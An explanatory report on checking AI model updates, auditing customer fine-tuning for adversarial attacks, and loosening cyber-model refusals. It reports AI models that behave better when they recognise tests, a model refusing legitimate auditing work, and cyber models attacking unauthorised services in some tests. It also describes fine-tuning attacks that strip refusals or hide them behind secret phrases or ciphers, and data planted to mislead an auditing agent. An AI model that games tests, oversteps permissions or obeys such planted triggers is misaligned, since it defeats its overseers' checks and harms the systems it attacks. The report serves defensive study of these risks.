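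When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, for example, it reassessed the model, found that it hadn't reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and gave it the same safeguards as the original. OpenAI tested for dangerous abilities at the highest reasoning effort, to find the most the model could do. It ran safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest effort, because most people use the model that way. That is sensible for estimating typical behaviour, but someone planning harm would choose the highest effort, so it would be useful to know how reliably the model refuses at that setting too.

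A light check that looks only at ability would have missed GPT-6.2 Astra's lost refusals. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on SecureBio's biology tests, so a reviewer who compared only those scores could reasonably have concluded that it was no more dangerous.

A light check should therefore include a small set of refusal tests run with and without classifiers, some old jailbreaks and a few long agent tasks. The developer can automate all of these. If the results match those of the previous version, it seems reasonable to skip a full audit of a minor update. If any result changes sharply, the developer should investigate further, even if the knowledge scores haven't changed.

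### When customers do the training

Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. The customer never gets the weights, but can end up with a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites an experiment in which ten training examples were enough to do this.

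Filtering the uploaded data can fail as a defence because each example in a malicious set may be harmless by itself. Testing the finished model with ordinary harmful questions can also fail, because some attacks teach the model to answer harmful requests only when they contain a secret phrase or use a private code.

Egler and colleagues gave the whole task to an auditing agent, a language model with tools. It could read the training examples, have other models summarise the entire set, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts, and write code. It could also rewrite the benchmark's prompts to match a pattern in the training data, for example by encoding them in a customer's private cipher. At the end it gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

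The researchers tested the agent on eight kinds of attack and five harmless jobs. They audited each one 20 times with each set of tools, which made 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs per set. The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent flagged when the researchers set the cut-off score to allow a given rate of false alarms.

| Tools | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
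|---|---|---|
| Questioning the models only | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading the training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| All tools except writing code | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Of the agent's tools, reading the training data helps most on its own, because the agent then knows what to look for when it questions the model. With all its tools, the agent caught every kind of attack at least some of the time. It did worst on a training job whose data consisted only of number sequences generated by a misbehaving model.

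The 56.2% detection rate is uncertain because it was measured at a 1% false-alarm rate, which means one false alarm in 100 harmless audits. The 95% interval for that false-alarm rate runs from nearly 0% to over 5%, and the 100 audits covered only five different jobs. The fourth row of the table shows how fragile such a result is. Adding the ability to write code seems to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, but it makes almost no difference at a 5% false-alarm rate. One or two harmless audits probably got very high scores in the fourth configuration, which forced the researchers to set a stricter cut-off. It is safer to say that the detection rate is somewhat more than half, with a few false alarms per hundred harmless audits.

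In a second design, a supervising agent read the reports of ten separate audits and could investigate further before giving a final score. With only the training data and the ability to question the models, it caught 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

Even if the false-alarm rate really were 1%, most alarms would be false, because most customers are honest. Suppose a company receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 20 are malicious. The agent would catch about 11 of those, miss about nine, and flag about 100 harmless jobs, so only about one alarm in ten would be real. The company could have people review all 111 flagged jobs, but it couldn't fairly ban the customers who submitted them based on the agent's flags alone.

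Some of the false alarms were partly justified. One harmless job trained a model on Kashmiri, a language with little training text, and the resulting model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals without anyone intending it. For security, whether the customer's copy still refuses matters more than whether the customer meant harm. A developer could respond to this kind of alarm by adding safety examples and retraining the copy, without accusing anyone.

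Egler and colleagues expect attackers to adapt, for example by adding training examples in which they assure the auditing agent that the data is safe. Their own attempts to distract the agent failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed. They chose Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor because the safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to handle weapons-related subjects or coded text. A developer that wants a strong model to do this work would need to exempt it from some of its restrictions.

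The agent looks for lost refusals, so it can miss fine-tuning that adds dangerous capability, which matters in biology. A drug company could fine-tune a model on years of unpublished laboratory results and get a much better virology assistant that still refuses everything it should. If someone later stole the account or jailbroke the model, they could get more from it than the original model's audit indicated. To measure the added capability, the developer would have to repeat the capability tests on the customer's copy, at least for customers who train on large amounts of data from a high-risk domain.

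### How developers loosen a restriction

Developers also use retraining to relax restrictions on purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and three days later it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less. The Next Web explains how both decisions fitted the same framework, which governs a model's capabilities, not who may use it. That is roughly right, although the framework does require adequate safeguards, and OpenAI counts customer vetting as one of them. The framework sets no standard for how good that vetting has to be.

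The case for loosening a restriction is strongest when refusals leave defenders without help. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that the staff who responded to the break-in at Hugging Face couldn't use frontier models during the incident. He thinks Daybreak Blue solves that problem.

OpenAI has widened access in steps. On 5 November it gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak Red. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all Red customers the same day and planned to give them all GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks. This order makes sense because a small group gives the company time to notice misuse, and an older model adds less to what attackers can get elsewhere.

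But the evidence for one of the two steps was weaker. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports a test of whether the models attack services they have no permission to attack. Without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided doing so in 99.93% of tests and GPT-5.6 Cyber in 94.49%. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Red customer, although it failed more than one test in 20. That model is less capable, so its mistakes may do less damage, and customers may give it clearer instructions. The Insider reports that OpenAI also worries that models may recognise such tests and behave better in them, which would make both figures too high.

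Testing a permissive model before widening access to it is more useful than extrapolating from the public model. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tested OpenAI's permissive models in a mock power-plant laboratory, where GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage protective equipment. OpenAI refined the safeguards afterwards. Testing the public model would have been much less informative, because that model would probably have refused most of the work.

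Developers need stronger evidence to loosen a restriction than to keep it, because they can't take back what users learn while it is loosened. They can still make the change itself reversible by starting with a few customers, recording what those customers do and setting a date to review the results. They should also say in advance what would make them tighten the restriction again, because otherwise the looser version tends to become permanent.

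### Did OpenAI put its restricted cyber abilities on general sale?

PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments and finance, claimed that OpenAI first let only vetted security teams use its most capable cyber model, then two weeks later put models with "comparable capabilities on open sale". PYMNTS doesn't name the restricted model, but the dates fit GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released 12 days before GPT-6.2.

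The claim about capability is plausible. OpenAI rates both models Critical. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym and GPT-6 Astra 42.4%, so the specialised model wasn't far ahead of the general one even before GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than GPT-6 Astra on browser flaws. But these results don't compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Cyber directly, and others suggest a smaller advance. thezvi notes that tests by the security firm Irregular showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that in those tests GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that exposed private data on a popular mobile operating system, but no model solved the 15 hardest challenges.

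Anyone can buy GPT-6.2 Astra, but the version on sale refuses much of what GPT-6 Cyber was built to do. OpenAI reduced these refusals only for the group it had approved for Daybreak Red. On RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks on remote systems, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra refused every one, even for a customer with Daybreak Blue. GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter defaults than GPT-6 Astra, so an ordinary buyer would probably have no more success with it.

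PYMNTS concludes that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as the banks' defenders. Both get the same tool if they buy the public version, but OpenAI describes that version as less useful for security work than its predecessor. A bank with Red approval would have a considerable advantage over a criminal with only a subscription.

The warning is still partly valid, because only refusals and classifiers keep an ordinary customer from using the ability. Before OpenAI adjusted those refusals, it found them easier to get past than GPT-6 Astra's. A bank would be wise to plan for attackers who sometimes get past the safeguards, and for others who use an open-weight model that has none.
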